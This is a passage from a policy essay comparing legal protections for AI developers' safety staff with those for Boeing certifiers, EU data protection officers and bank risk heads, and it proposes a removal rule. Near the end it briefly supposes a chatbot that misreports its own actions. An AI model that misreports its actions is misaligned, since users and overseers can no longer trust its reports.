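Bullock and Arnold noted in 2025 that industry had not substantially opposed the bill, and they thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. More than 20 advocacy groups endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But in July 2026, the tracking site PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still showed the bill in the Senate committee that had received it 14 months earlier.

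Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried another route in June 2026, submitting nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among hundreds of amendments that senators could call up later. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Wider talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

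By early December, there were no reports that Congress had enacted the bill or the amendment. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

A rival proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect less. Obernolte, who also sponsored the House whistleblower bill, released a draft with Democratic Congresswoman Lori Trahan in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes protection for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, with the same double back pay, but does not mention protection for those who report dangers that break no law. The draft would also, for three years, override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development.

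The draft would require large developers, under federal law, to follow their published safety frameworks, so researchers anywhere in the country would be protected if they reported a skipped test. But a researcher in California might lose SB 53's protection for warning of a catastrophic risk when no rule has been broken. California's general whistleblower law would still apply, because the draft leaves in place laws that cover every industry.

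### The record of Sarbanes-Oxley

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of securities rules. It may soon apply directly to AI safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. A researcher who reported that her company had misled investors about its safety tests could then have a claim, even if Congress never passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

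Employees rarely won early whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) covers the law's first three years, when OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6%) and administrative law judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5%). Many employees lost on legal points, such as whether the law covered their employer or their type of report, before anyone decided why they had been dismissed.

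According to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had also worked on the law, complained in 2010 that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases because it read the law too narrowly. Many of those employees worked for subsidiaries of public companies. Congress amended the law that year to cover them, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended it to employees of contractors. The AI bill defines who is covered much more broadly from the start, but it does not define an "appropriate" response, which could cause the same kind of preliminary dispute.

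Later official figures are higher because they include settlements. The Government Accountability Office found that 21% of the whistleblower complaints OSHA closed in the 2007 financial year, under all the laws it then enforced, ended in the employee's favour. Nearly all of these were settlements rather than rulings.

A low rate of favourable rulings does not by itself show that valid claims fail. Suppose employees file 100 complaints, 30 of them valid. Employers settle 20 of the valid ones to avoid handing over their messages, six employees move to federal court, and OSHA rules for the other four. It correctly dismisses the 70 invalid complaints. Employees then win about 5% of OSHA's rulings, although every valid claim led to a settlement, a favourable ruling or a chance in court. But OSHA's figures would be the same if all 70 dismissed complaints had been valid.

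Complaining to OSHA is free and does not require a lawyer, so the process probably attracts many weak claims. Finding out how many good claims fail requires examining the files. The Labor Department's inspector general did so in 2010 and found that about 80% of the investigations lacked at least one essential step. This finding is a better reason for concern than the success rate, although it does not prove the results were wrong.

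Settlements also have drawbacks that the figures don't show. An employee may give up her job in exchange for money because she cannot afford to wait, and her colleagues never learn whether the company retaliated.

Delay makes settlement more attractive. The inspector general reported in 2020 that OSHA took about nine months on average to close a whistleblower investigation, several times the 60 days the aviation procedure allows.

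Going to court can take far longer, as it did for Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS who wrote reports on mortgage-backed securities for the bank's customers. Securities rules required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. He said that leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make the reports more favourable to the bank's business. He told his supervisor, who advised him not to alienate the desk. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, soon after a strong performance review, and said it did so to cut costs.

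The Labor Department did not decide his complaint within 180 days, so Murray went to federal court. A jury found for him in 2017, and the judge awarded him about $900,000 plus legal fees. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not. The appeals court then found another error in the jury instructions and in 2025 ordered a new trial, 13 years after his dismissal.

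Murray's work was much like a safety researcher's. He gave his employer's customers an independent assessment, and the part of the business that stood to gain wanted a more favorable one. He had a claim because a securities rule required his independence. No federal rule requires a developer to let its safety staff reach their own conclusions about a model, and the AI bill would not create one.

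## Private employees whose posts already carry protection

Some laws go further than the securities rule in Trevor Murray's case and protect private employees who hold particular posts. They cover Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the US government, data protection officers in the European Union, and heads of risk at EU banks. Like AI safety staff, these people have to tell their employer about problems that could delay or stop its plans.

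### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Before Boeing can deliver an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must have approved the design, and someone with the FAA's authority must certify that the individual aircraft matches it and is safe to fly. The FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers' own employees, known as unit members, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

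Boeing has more than 1,000 unit members, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel that Congress ordered. They inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests. While a unit member does this work, she is legally distinct from Boeing and has to act independently of it, but Boeing still employs her and sets her pay.

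No other private job comes as close to an AI release decision as that of a Boeing unit member, who has to say whether a finished aircraft is ready while the customer waits. But she is in a stronger position than an AI safety researcher, because Boeing needs her signature, whereas an AI developer's leadership can overrule a researcher's advice. She also compares the aircraft with an approved design and federal regulations, so her refusal rests on more than her own estimate of a risk.

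Unit members still came under pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a House committee disclosed in 2020, 39% of the delegated employees who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787.

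### The ban on interference

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. One section, codified as *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's delegated work. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally and also take action against the company.

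"Interference" has a narrow definition. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think the supervisor intended as improper influence. It also covers assigning a unit member duties that conflict with her delegated work. A manager who shouts at an inspector to sign clearly violates the section, but one who silently gives her a smaller pay rise probably doesn't.

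The section does not mention dismissal, so a unit member who lost her job would have to use the aviation whistleblower law of 2000, whose procedure the federal AI bill would borrow. She would find the procedure easier to use than an AI researcher would under the bill, because she could report an aircraft that fails an FAA standard as a violation.

A unit member who experiences interference must promptly report it to an office inside Boeing. That office investigates and reports its findings and any company action to the FAA. Boeing therefore conducts the first inquiry into its own supervisors, as the Post Office did with the railway mail clerks' complaints, but unlike the Post Office, it must pass the complaint on to an outside agency.

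### Fear of retaliation

In a year-long review, the FAA's expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. By then Boeing had moved management of the unit away from the company's design engineers and business divisions and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel found that these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking".

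Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who had a say in her pay and career, also took part in the annual assessment of her work for the FAA. Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also end up investigating safety reports from their own part of the company, which made some employees reluctant to report anything.

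The panel did not measure how common retaliation was, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have affected their answers. Its findings are better evidence about the structure than about how often retaliation occurs. They show several ways to punish an employee without dismissing or threatening her, and the 2020 ban covers few of them.

The regulator could also undermine the people working on its behalf. FAA staff described cases in which agency managers reached agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. If a unit member risks her career by refusing to sign, her refusal achieves little if an FAA manager then concedes to Boeing. The agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation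 Authorizations* (2024).

### Slow investigations and small fines

The FAA has investigated complaints of pressure slowly. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, covers 34 such complaints that Boeing had passed on to the agency. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average, although the agency's procedure allowed 75. Boeing had contributed to the delay by leaving out details the FAA needed, but it had begun notifying the agency of complaints within seven days, down from almost six months before 2023.

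The people who ran the FAA's inspections did not always know about the complaints. In August 2023, they began the process of letting Boeing certify its own 737s and 787s again, unaware that colleagues were investigating allegations of pressure on unit members. They told the auditors that pressure was most likely at the final inspection, because it is the last step before delivery. Senior officials had not yet approved the change when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

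The auditors described one protection that came from scheduling rather than from limits on punishment. When unit members did the final inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time and leave them too little time to check it before delivery. The FAA's inspectors required Boeing to book inspections in advance, which gave Boeing less opportunity to pressure them.

The FAA has fined Boeing over interference at least twice. In August 2020 the FAA alleged that managers outside the unit had put undue pressure on unit members between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during the inspection of a 787 in February 2020. Boeing agreed the following year to pay $1,217,854. The FAA had also accused the company of retaliating against a manager in the unit who had reported undue pressure. It dropped that charge after reconsidering "the adequacy of the evidence" and reduced the penalty by $33,333,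 according to the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2021). Even a federal regulator with access to the company's records could not build a retaliation case that satisfied it. If it had succeeded, the money would have gone to the Treasury, as it would have under the Pendleton Act.

The second case concerned a 737 MAX. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most were quality control failures at Boeing and a supplier, some of them connected with the Alaska Airlines accident. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA itself was issuing the final certificates for that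 model at the time, so this sign-off was presumably an earlier step.

Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but neither side disclosed this until the FAA told Reuters in September (Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*). Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the fine inadequate and said a company of Boeing's size could treat it as a cost of doing business. The figures support him, since the whole fine was about 0.005% of Boeing's 2024 revenue and interference was only one of the violations it covered.

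All the fines the FAA announced in 2025 were against the company. The 2020 ban applies to supervisors, and the person who applied the pressure may not have been one. Shepardson describes that person as a co-worker of the employee who was pressured. A colleague from the delivery team can put pressure on an inspector without having formal power over her.

The FAA has much more powerful tools than fines. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. It also issued the final certificates itself until it was satisfied with Boeing's production. In July 2026 it announced that Boeing could again issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Unit members will therefore return to the stage where the FAA's managers expected the most pressure, which will be the most severe test yet of the 2020 ban.

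Boeing's other safety staff do not have this protection. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes a suit in which a manager at Wisk Aero alleges that the company cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline, then fired the manager for reporting it internally. Unless the manager also did delegated work, the ban on interference would not apply, and the case would depend on ordinary whistleblower law.

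### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These organisations include public authorities and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation on its legal duties, checks whether it complies and deals with the national data protection authority. She cannot veto decisions, and the organisation remains responsible for the result if it rejects her advice.

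Under Article 38(3), she reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not instruct her on how to do these tasks or dismiss or penalise her "for performing" them. The ban on dismissal and penalties is a forbidden-motive rule like the Pendleton Act's, except that the protected activity is the work itself.

In 2017 guidance, European regulators applied the rule to a disagreement much like one over a model release. Suppose an officer believes that a planned use of personal data is likely to be high-risk and advises the company to do a formal impact assessment. The company can disagree and go ahead, but it cannot dismiss her for the advice. Under the guidance, blocking a promotion or withholding a benefit counts as a penalty, and so does threatening to do either. The guidance also recommends that an officer be able to make her dissent clear to top management when the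 company rejects her advice.

So the law can protect advice even when giving it is the employee's job. The US Supreme Court declined to provide that protection for public employees in *Garcetti*. The officer does not have to show that the company broke the law or that her advice was correct. The company can still dismiss her for theft, harassment or similar misconduct.

National authorities can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the article. The officer can also go to court, but the company can still give another reason for dismissing her.

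### Germany's just-cause rule

Germany closed much of that gap. If the law requires a company to have a data protection officer, the company can remove her from the role or dismiss her from her job only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to justify ending a contract without notice. The protection against dismissal lasts for a year after she leaves the role, so the company cannot get around it by appointing someone else and then immediately dismissing her.

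Two companies challenged the rule as stricter than EU law permits, and both cases went to the EU's Court of Justice. In the first, *Leistritz* (C-534/20, 2022), a Nuremberg engineering company hired a head of its legal team in January 2018 and made that person data protection officer in February. In July it dismissed the officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource both its legal work and data protection.

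If the company dismissed the officer because of a reorganisation, as it said, Article 38(3) did not protect her, because the reason had nothing to do with how she performed her tasks. She had also worked there for less than six months, so Germany's general law on unfair dismissal did not yet cover her. But the German courts that first heard the case held that a reorganisation was not just cause for dismissal. The Court of Justice found that EU law allowed member states to give more protection than Article 38(3), and the Federal Labour Court then confirmed that the dismissal was invalid.

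The just-cause rule protected the officer whether or not the company's explanation was honest, so the officer did not have to prove that the reorganisation was a pretext, and might have been unable to. The main drawback of such a rule for employers is that it applies even when their explanation is honest.

However, the Court of Justice held that national protection must not undermine the regulation's aims, as it would if it kept in office someone who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or did not perform the tasks properly. This limit matters for any post whose holder checks for danger, because a law that prevented the removal of an incompetent checker would defeat its own purpose.

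The second case, *X-FAB* (C-453/21, 2023), concerned a data protection officer at a chipmaker in Dresden who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer in 2017 after a regulator objected to his holding both posts. The Court of Justice again accepted Germany's just-cause rule. It added that an officer has a conflict of interest if his other duties involve deciding why and how the company processes personal data, and left the national court to decide whether this officer's did. The Federal Labour Court held in 2023 that the two posts were generally incompatible and that the company was entitled to remove him.

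The officer in *Leistritz* kept the job and the one in *X-FAB* lost the role, which suggests that courts can apply a just-cause rule to a specialist post without making its holder impossible to remove. The judges did not have to assess the quality of the officer's advice in either case. They would face a harder question if a company claimed its officer had bad judgement. Both cases were also slow, with the Federal Labour Court ruling more than four years after Leistritz dismissed its officer and more than five years after X-FAB removed its own.

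The record outside the courts is mixed. Twenty-five European data protection authorities surveyed organisations and their data protection officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. They found that many officers had the skills and standing they needed, but others lacked resources, did not report to top management or were not fully independent. The best-known fines concern conflicts of interest. Berlin's authority, for example, fined an online retailer's subsidiary €525,000 in 2022 because its officer also managed companies whose data processing he was supposed to check. Regulators can usually use the organisation chart to prove that a post is badly designed, which is easier than proving why a company dismissed someone.

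Companies can also avoid the strictest protection by hiring an outside officer. Article 38(3) covers contractors too, but Germany's rule on employment does not help a contractor whose contract runs out.

### Heads of risk at banks

Paul Moore ran the regulatory risk department at HBOS, a large British bank, and warned that its sales culture was getting out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004, and the bank replaced him with a sales manager who had not worked in risk management. By the time Moore told a parliamentary committee about this in 2009, HBOS had collapsed and another bank had taken it over. Crosby denied that the warnings had anything to do with the dismissal. HBOS had described the dismissal as part of a reorganisation, and a review by the accounting firm KPMG had accepted that account.

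The EU's 2013 capital requirements directive is meant to stop a chief executive from making that decision alone. Article 76(5) requires every bank to have a risk management function that is independent of its lending and trading staff. The head of risk must be able to take warnings directly to the supervisory board or, where a bank has none, to the directors in their role of overseeing the executives. The bank may not remove the head of risk without that body's prior approval.

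The rule does not prohibit any motive for removal or require a good reason. The directors may approve a removal because they dislike the person's advice, as long as they approve it in advance. But the rule changes who makes the decision. An executive who wants to remove a critic has to explain this to the directors, who oversee him, and the critic has the right to speak to them directly.

The rule also covers moving someone out of the post without dismissing them. In 2007 the American bank Lehman Brothers, which failed the following year, replaced its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and moved her to a job in government relations. A European bank would need its directors' approval to do the same.

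The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities supervise the rest. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, a significant bank should promptly tell its supervisor when the directors approve a removal, and give the main reasons. The supervisor cannot veto the removal, but it can ask questions and has many other ways to put pressure on the bank. The directive allows fines of up to 10% of a bank's annual net turnover for governance failures.

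Under the same guidelines, the head of risk should be able to challenge management's decisions, and the bank should formally document the grounds for the objection. A bank may also give the head of risk a veto over decisions below board level, such as whether to make a particular loan, if it defines the veto's scope and an appeals procedure.

There is little public evidence on whether the approval rule works, because boards and supervisors rarely disclose why a head of risk left. Research on American banks indirectly supports giving heads of risk a strong position. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that large US banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis, measured partly by the chief risk officer's status and pay, were less exposed to extreme losses. In 2012 Vincent Aebi and colleagues found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported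 to the board instead of the chief executive. But the banks' caution may explain both results, since cautious banks may give risk officers more authority and also take fewer risks, and neither study tested a rule on removal.

The protection covers one person in each bank. An analyst who reports that a trading position is dangerous can lose her job without any director hearing about it. The directors may also want the profits as much as the chief executive does. HBOS's non-executives did not stop its expansion and might well have approved Moore's dismissal if asked.

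### The rules compared

| Protected person | What the employer may not do | Who enforces it | Penalty or remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing unit member | Interfere with delegated work, mainly through threats or harassment | FAA | Fines on supervisors and the company | Fines in 2021 and 2026; slow investigations; fear of retaliation persists |
| Data protection officer, EU rule | Dismiss or penalise for performing the role | Data protection authorities and courts | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | Many officers independent; best-known fines concern conflicts of interest |
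| Data protection officer, German rule | Remove or dismiss without just cause | Labour courts | The dismissal is invalid | Officer won in *Leistritz*; company won in *X-FAB* |
| Head of risk at an EU bank | Remove without the directors' prior approval | The directors, then bank supervisors | Fines of up to 10% of turnover | Little public evidence |

Boeing's unit members have the weakest protection against dismissal of these groups, although their decisions matter most. A data protection officer in Germany has the strongest protection but can only advise. The difference makes some sense, because a company gives up less when the person it can't dismiss is an adviser it can ignore. AI safety staff also mostly advise, so a just-cause rule for them would reduce a developer's control over its releases less than it might fear.

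Only the German rule reliably gives the individual her job back. The FAA's fines do not help the inspector who was pressured, and the directive gives a bank's former head of risk no claim of her own. In aviation and banking, the law protects the post mainly to protect passengers or depositors, and the person who holds it benefits only as far as that purpose requires.

All these posts exist to meet a legal duty. A Boeing aircraft needs its certificate, a company that monitors people on a large scale must have a data protection officer, and a bank must have a risk function. An employer that removes a difficult person must therefore fill the post again, and the successor will have the same duties and the same right to object. Without the legal duty, the employer could abolish both the post and its protection.

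Each post also has an outside supervisor that deals with the company regularly and can cause it trouble over matters other than the dismissal. The Civil Service Commission of the 1880s had a similar interest in who worked for the government but no comparable power over the departments. The FAA can slow down a factory, but it has not always used that power on behalf of unit members, and its managers sometimes overruled them. An outside supervisor therefore helps dissenters only to the extent that it is willing to back them.

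### What AI developers' safety staff have

Safety staff at AI developers do not hold posts of this kind. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act place duties on the company, but neither requires it to appoint someone whose objections it must hear and whom it may not freely dismiss. A developer could dissolve its safety team and assign safety testing to product engineers, as long as the tests still met the legal requirements.

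California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models sold in the EU. Both oversee AI companies but have no formal relationship with the employees who test the models. An FAA inspector knows which Boeing employees act for the agency, and a data protection authority receives each data protection officer's contact details, but the AI Office has no comparable list of model testers.

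The nearest European counterpart is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. It commits developers to give staff who assess serious risks enough independence to do so without bias, and not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about those risks. A developer can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, so the commitments matter somewhat to the AI Office. But the code does not restrict dismissals for other reasons, and an employee cannot enforce it as she could a statute.

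Some companies have created senior safety roles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The duties of these roles resemble those of a bank's head of risk, but no law required the companies to create them, and none restricts how the companies remove the people who hold them.

The one exception inside the same companies is the data protection officer, whom a developer generally needs if it handles Europeans' personal data on a large scale. Article 38(3) of the GDPR bars the company from dismissing or penalising the officer for advising, for example, that a new chatbot needs an impact assessment before launch because it remembers what users say about their health. The article does not protect a safety researcher who advises against the same launch because the chatbot misreports its own actions.

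## A removal protection written for AI developers

Section 13 of the Pendleton Act forbade federal officials to discharge, promote or degrade a colleague "for giving or withholding or neglecting to make any contribution" to a political purpose. Rewritten for AI developers, it might read:

> No AI developer may dismiss, demote or sideline a member of its safety staff, or threaten to do so, for giving, withholding or recording a safety judgement on a release decision.

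This wording is an invented illustration, not taken from any bill. "Giving" a judgement covers advising against a release. "Withholding" covers refusing to sign a statement that a model is safe, as Allan McDonald refused to sign for the Challenger launch. "Recording" covers writing down the disagreement where a board, regulator or court can later find it. A company sidelines someone if it lets her keep her title but takes away the projects, model access, computing power or meetings she needs to do her work. Without that word, the rule would miss cases like that of the Philadelphia letter carriers, whom the post office only moved to other routes.

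The rule would protect judgements that safety staff give inside the company, to a regulator, or to an outside evaluator the company has approved. It would not protect staff who publish those judgements. Because of cases like Hamilton Shidy's, the rule would also need a second sentence protecting anyone who gives evidence about a safety judgement.

### Where the analogy breaks

Congress could make the 1883 ban on firing clerks who refused to give money to a political party absolute, because those payments had nothing to do with a clerk's work. Judging safety is part of a researcher's job, so an absolute ban on firing researchers for their judgements would force a developer to keep a tester who predicts a catastrophe from every test result.

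One solution is to let the developer discipline a researcher for inventing data or skipping a required test, but not for concluding that the model was unsafe. A tribunal could ask whether the developer would have punished the same work if it had favoured release. If two testers both relied on too few trials and only the one who objected to release lost her job, the number of trials is probably a pretext for firing her. In a team of five, however, there may be nobody to compare her with.

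Dissent is also harder to observe than an unpaid assessment, since a researcher may voice her doubts in a meeting where nobody takes minutes. A log of formal dissents, each with a date and the name of the release, would serve the same purpose as the party's list of who had paid. But people write more guardedly when they expect a court to read what they wrote.

The analogy to the civil service fails most clearly on hiring. Neutral examinations removed a party boss's reason to dismiss someone, because he could no longer give the job to a supporter. But a developer that wants to release a model benefits as soon as a dissenter leaves, regardless of who replaces her.

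The parties' leaders also had reason to accept limits because each party could expect to lose office one day and leave its own appointees working under its opponents. But a developer's chief executive has little reason to expect that he will ever need the protection given to a safety researcher.

### Who is covered, and what the company must write down

A rule can define the people it protects by their job or by what they do. California's SB 53 uses the job, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* quotes a critic who complains that the law excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees who do not work directly on the relevant risks. A company could also get around a job-based definition by assigning the testing to people whose jobs are not covered. But if the rule covered everyone, any employee who feared dismissal could gain protection by filing an objection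 to the next release.

A compromise would protect any safety judgement that the developer had asked for, including one from a contractor. The faster remedies would be limited to safety staff listed on a register that the developer would file with a regulator. The regulator would then know whom to ask about a release, and would notice if names began to disappear from the register.

The rule should also say that it covers reports made as part of routine work. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call such reports "duty speech" and warn that employers may otherwise argue that a tester who reported a danger was merely doing her job.

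Written reasons are the easiest of the protections to provide, because they need no tribunal. The developer would have to give them on the day of the dismissal, in enough detail to check, and could not later rely on other reasons it already knew about. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Korbak which messages to METR it objected to. It would not have had to tell anyone else, except a tribunal if he complained.

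### Proof and forum

The contributing-factor test suits the draft rule because a developer will often have more than one reason for a dismissal. Ganz and Koch would add California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, but it would almost never lapse for people who routinely report dangers. It would be more selective if it applied only when a researcher had filed a formal dissent from a named release before the company began any disciplinary inquiry.

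A tribunal would have to handle secret technical evidence quickly. An ordinary court can seal documents but may take years. Arbitration is faster, but a company that drafts the agreement has a large say in how arbitrators are chosen. A small panel with a judge and two technical members, sitting in private and publishing a short summary, might suit these cases better. The panel would decide why the company had dismissed the employee, without having to decide whether the model was safe. The technical members would mainly help the panel recognise implausible criticism of her methods.

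### Interim reinstatement and the vacancy

Reinstatement does little once the model has been released, so the first weeks after a dismissal matter most. Gitau and colleagues mention two precedents for returning employees to work before a final ruling. California's Labor Commissioner can ask a court for a temporary order after finding reasonable cause to believe an employer has broken the law. Under the federal Mine Act, a miner who claims to have been dismissed for complaining about safety goes back to work while the case continues, unless the claim is frivolous.

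Mine operators sometimes agree to pay a dismissed miner's wages while his case is pending, without letting him return to work. That arrangement would suit an AI developer, because it would keep the researcher out of the release decision for only the cost of her salary. Interim reinstatement would therefore have to let her resume reviewing the model she had objected to.

The Pendleton Act's examinations determined who could fill a vacancy. At an AI developer, what happens to the previous employee's objection matters more. The rule could require the company to fill the post within a set time, bar the executive responsible for the release from choosing the successor, and require the successor to answer any open objection in writing before the release. A successor who defers to management could still dismiss the objection in a paragraph, but a regulator would know who wrote it and could question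 them.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month's delay to a release would cost a developer $50 million in profit, and dismissing the researcher who objects would cut the chance of that delay from 30% to 10%. The dismissal is then worth $10 million to the company (20% of $50 million). Suppose also that the researcher has a 20% chance of winning a finding of retaliation.

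The company's expected gain from dismissing her is

gain = *d* × *V* × (1 − *r*) − *p* × *C*

where *V* is the cost of the delay, *d* is how much the dismissal reduces the chance of it, *r* is the chance that a tribunal returns her to the review in time, *p* is the chance of a finding against the company, and *C* is what the finding costs. The table applies each remedy separately, with a 20% chance of success.

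| Remedy | Expected reduction in the company's $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| Fine of $10,000, California's maximum penalty | $2,000 |
| Damages and legal fees of $2 million | $400,000 |
| Reinstatement before the release decision | $2 million |
| Fine of 1% of revenue, for a company with revenue of $5 billion | $10 million |

With the same chance of success, timely reinstatement reduces the company's expected gain from the dismissal a thousand times as much as the small fine does. Its effect also grows with the stakes, because it removes part of that gain. If the delay would cost $500 million, reinstatement would reduce the expected gain by $20 million, while the fine would still reduce it by $2,000. Reinstatement ordered after the release has no such effect, because *r* is then zero.

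Reinstatement alone would leave the dismissal profitable. Even if she had a 90% chance of returning in time, the company would expect to gain $1 million. In the example, a fine of 1% of revenue would by itself only cancel the gain, but combined with reinstatement it would produce an expected loss of $2 million.

Gitau and colleagues make a similar point about scale by comparing a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a year that a company might spend on paying its staff in shares. The payout is 0.01% of that amount.

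The formula leaves out bad publicity, the resignations of colleagues and the risk that a lawsuit exposes internal messages. These may hurt a developer more than any fine, and they help explain why companies with little to fear from the law still tolerate much dissent. The formula also treats the company as one person, but the decision usually belongs to a manager who would receive only a small part of the gain. Suppose he expects a $50,000 bonus for an on-time launch. A 20% chance of a $300,000 fine that the company is barred from reimbursing would cost him $60,000 on average, which is more than the bonus. The Pendleton Act's fines fell on the official personally, and this may be worth copying, though with a civil standard of proof.

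### Five legal routes

| Route | Who must agree to it | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | The employee or an agency | The legislature |
| Individual just-cause contract | The developer and the employee | The employee | Both parties, or the developer when the contract expires |
| Consent of the board or trustees | The board, or whoever controls the company's charter | Mainly the directors or trustees | Usually the same people |
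| Collective agreement | The developer and a union | The union, usually through arbitration | Either side, once it expires |
| Condition of government contracts | Congress, the president or the agency that buys the model | Mainly the buying agency | A later administration, unless Congress enacted it |

Only a statute would cover every developer at once, and a company that accepted delays on its own could lose business to its rivals. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, protecting whistleblowers has attracted unusually wide support, including from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That support was for protecting reports of danger or illegality, but employers might resist a rule that also protected an employee who merely thought a lawful release unwise.

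American removal protections can cover private employees, as Montana's just-cause rule has since 1987 (Montana Code Annotated, *Elements of wrongful discharge*, 2023). But PEER's *State Legislation Protecting State Employee Whistleblowers* (2024) notes that Montana employers have "the broadest discretion" over managers, which could leave the head of a safety team with little protection.

The remedy is also weak. Montana Code Annotated's *Remedies* (2023) allows up to four years of lost wages and benefits, minus what the employee earned or could have earned elsewhere. A researcher who lost $50,000 a month and found a job at the same pay after two months could recover about $100,000, plus interest. The statute does not provide for reinstatement, and it allows punitive damages only for actual fraud or malice. For a developer with $10 million at stake, Montana's rule would change little beyond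 requiring the developer to give a good reason for the firing.

A researcher whom several companies want to hire could negotiate a just-cause clause now, without any legislation. Courts rarely order a company to take back an employee under such a clause, so it would need to make dismissal expensive, for example by vesting all her remaining shares at once. Junior testers most need this protection, but they have the least bargaining power to get it.

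Requiring the consent of a board committee or trustees before removal would suit the head of safety, as a similar rule does for heads of risk at European banks. It would be impractical to extend this requirement to every tester, and a dismissed employee usually cannot sue the company for ignoring its own governance rules.

A union could negotiate a removal protection for the whole safety team. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on LessWrong, is pessimistic about unionising in the United States because companies do not have to bargain over business strategy and the law does not protect supervisors. Many researchers also depend on their employer for a visa or hold unvested shares that they would not risk in a strike. A union probably could not make a developer bargain over a veto on releases, but the limit on bargaining is less of a problem for a removal protection, since discipline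 and dismissal are ordinary subjects of bargaining. A commenter on the post noted that union contracts already contain just-cause clauses, and that leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor.

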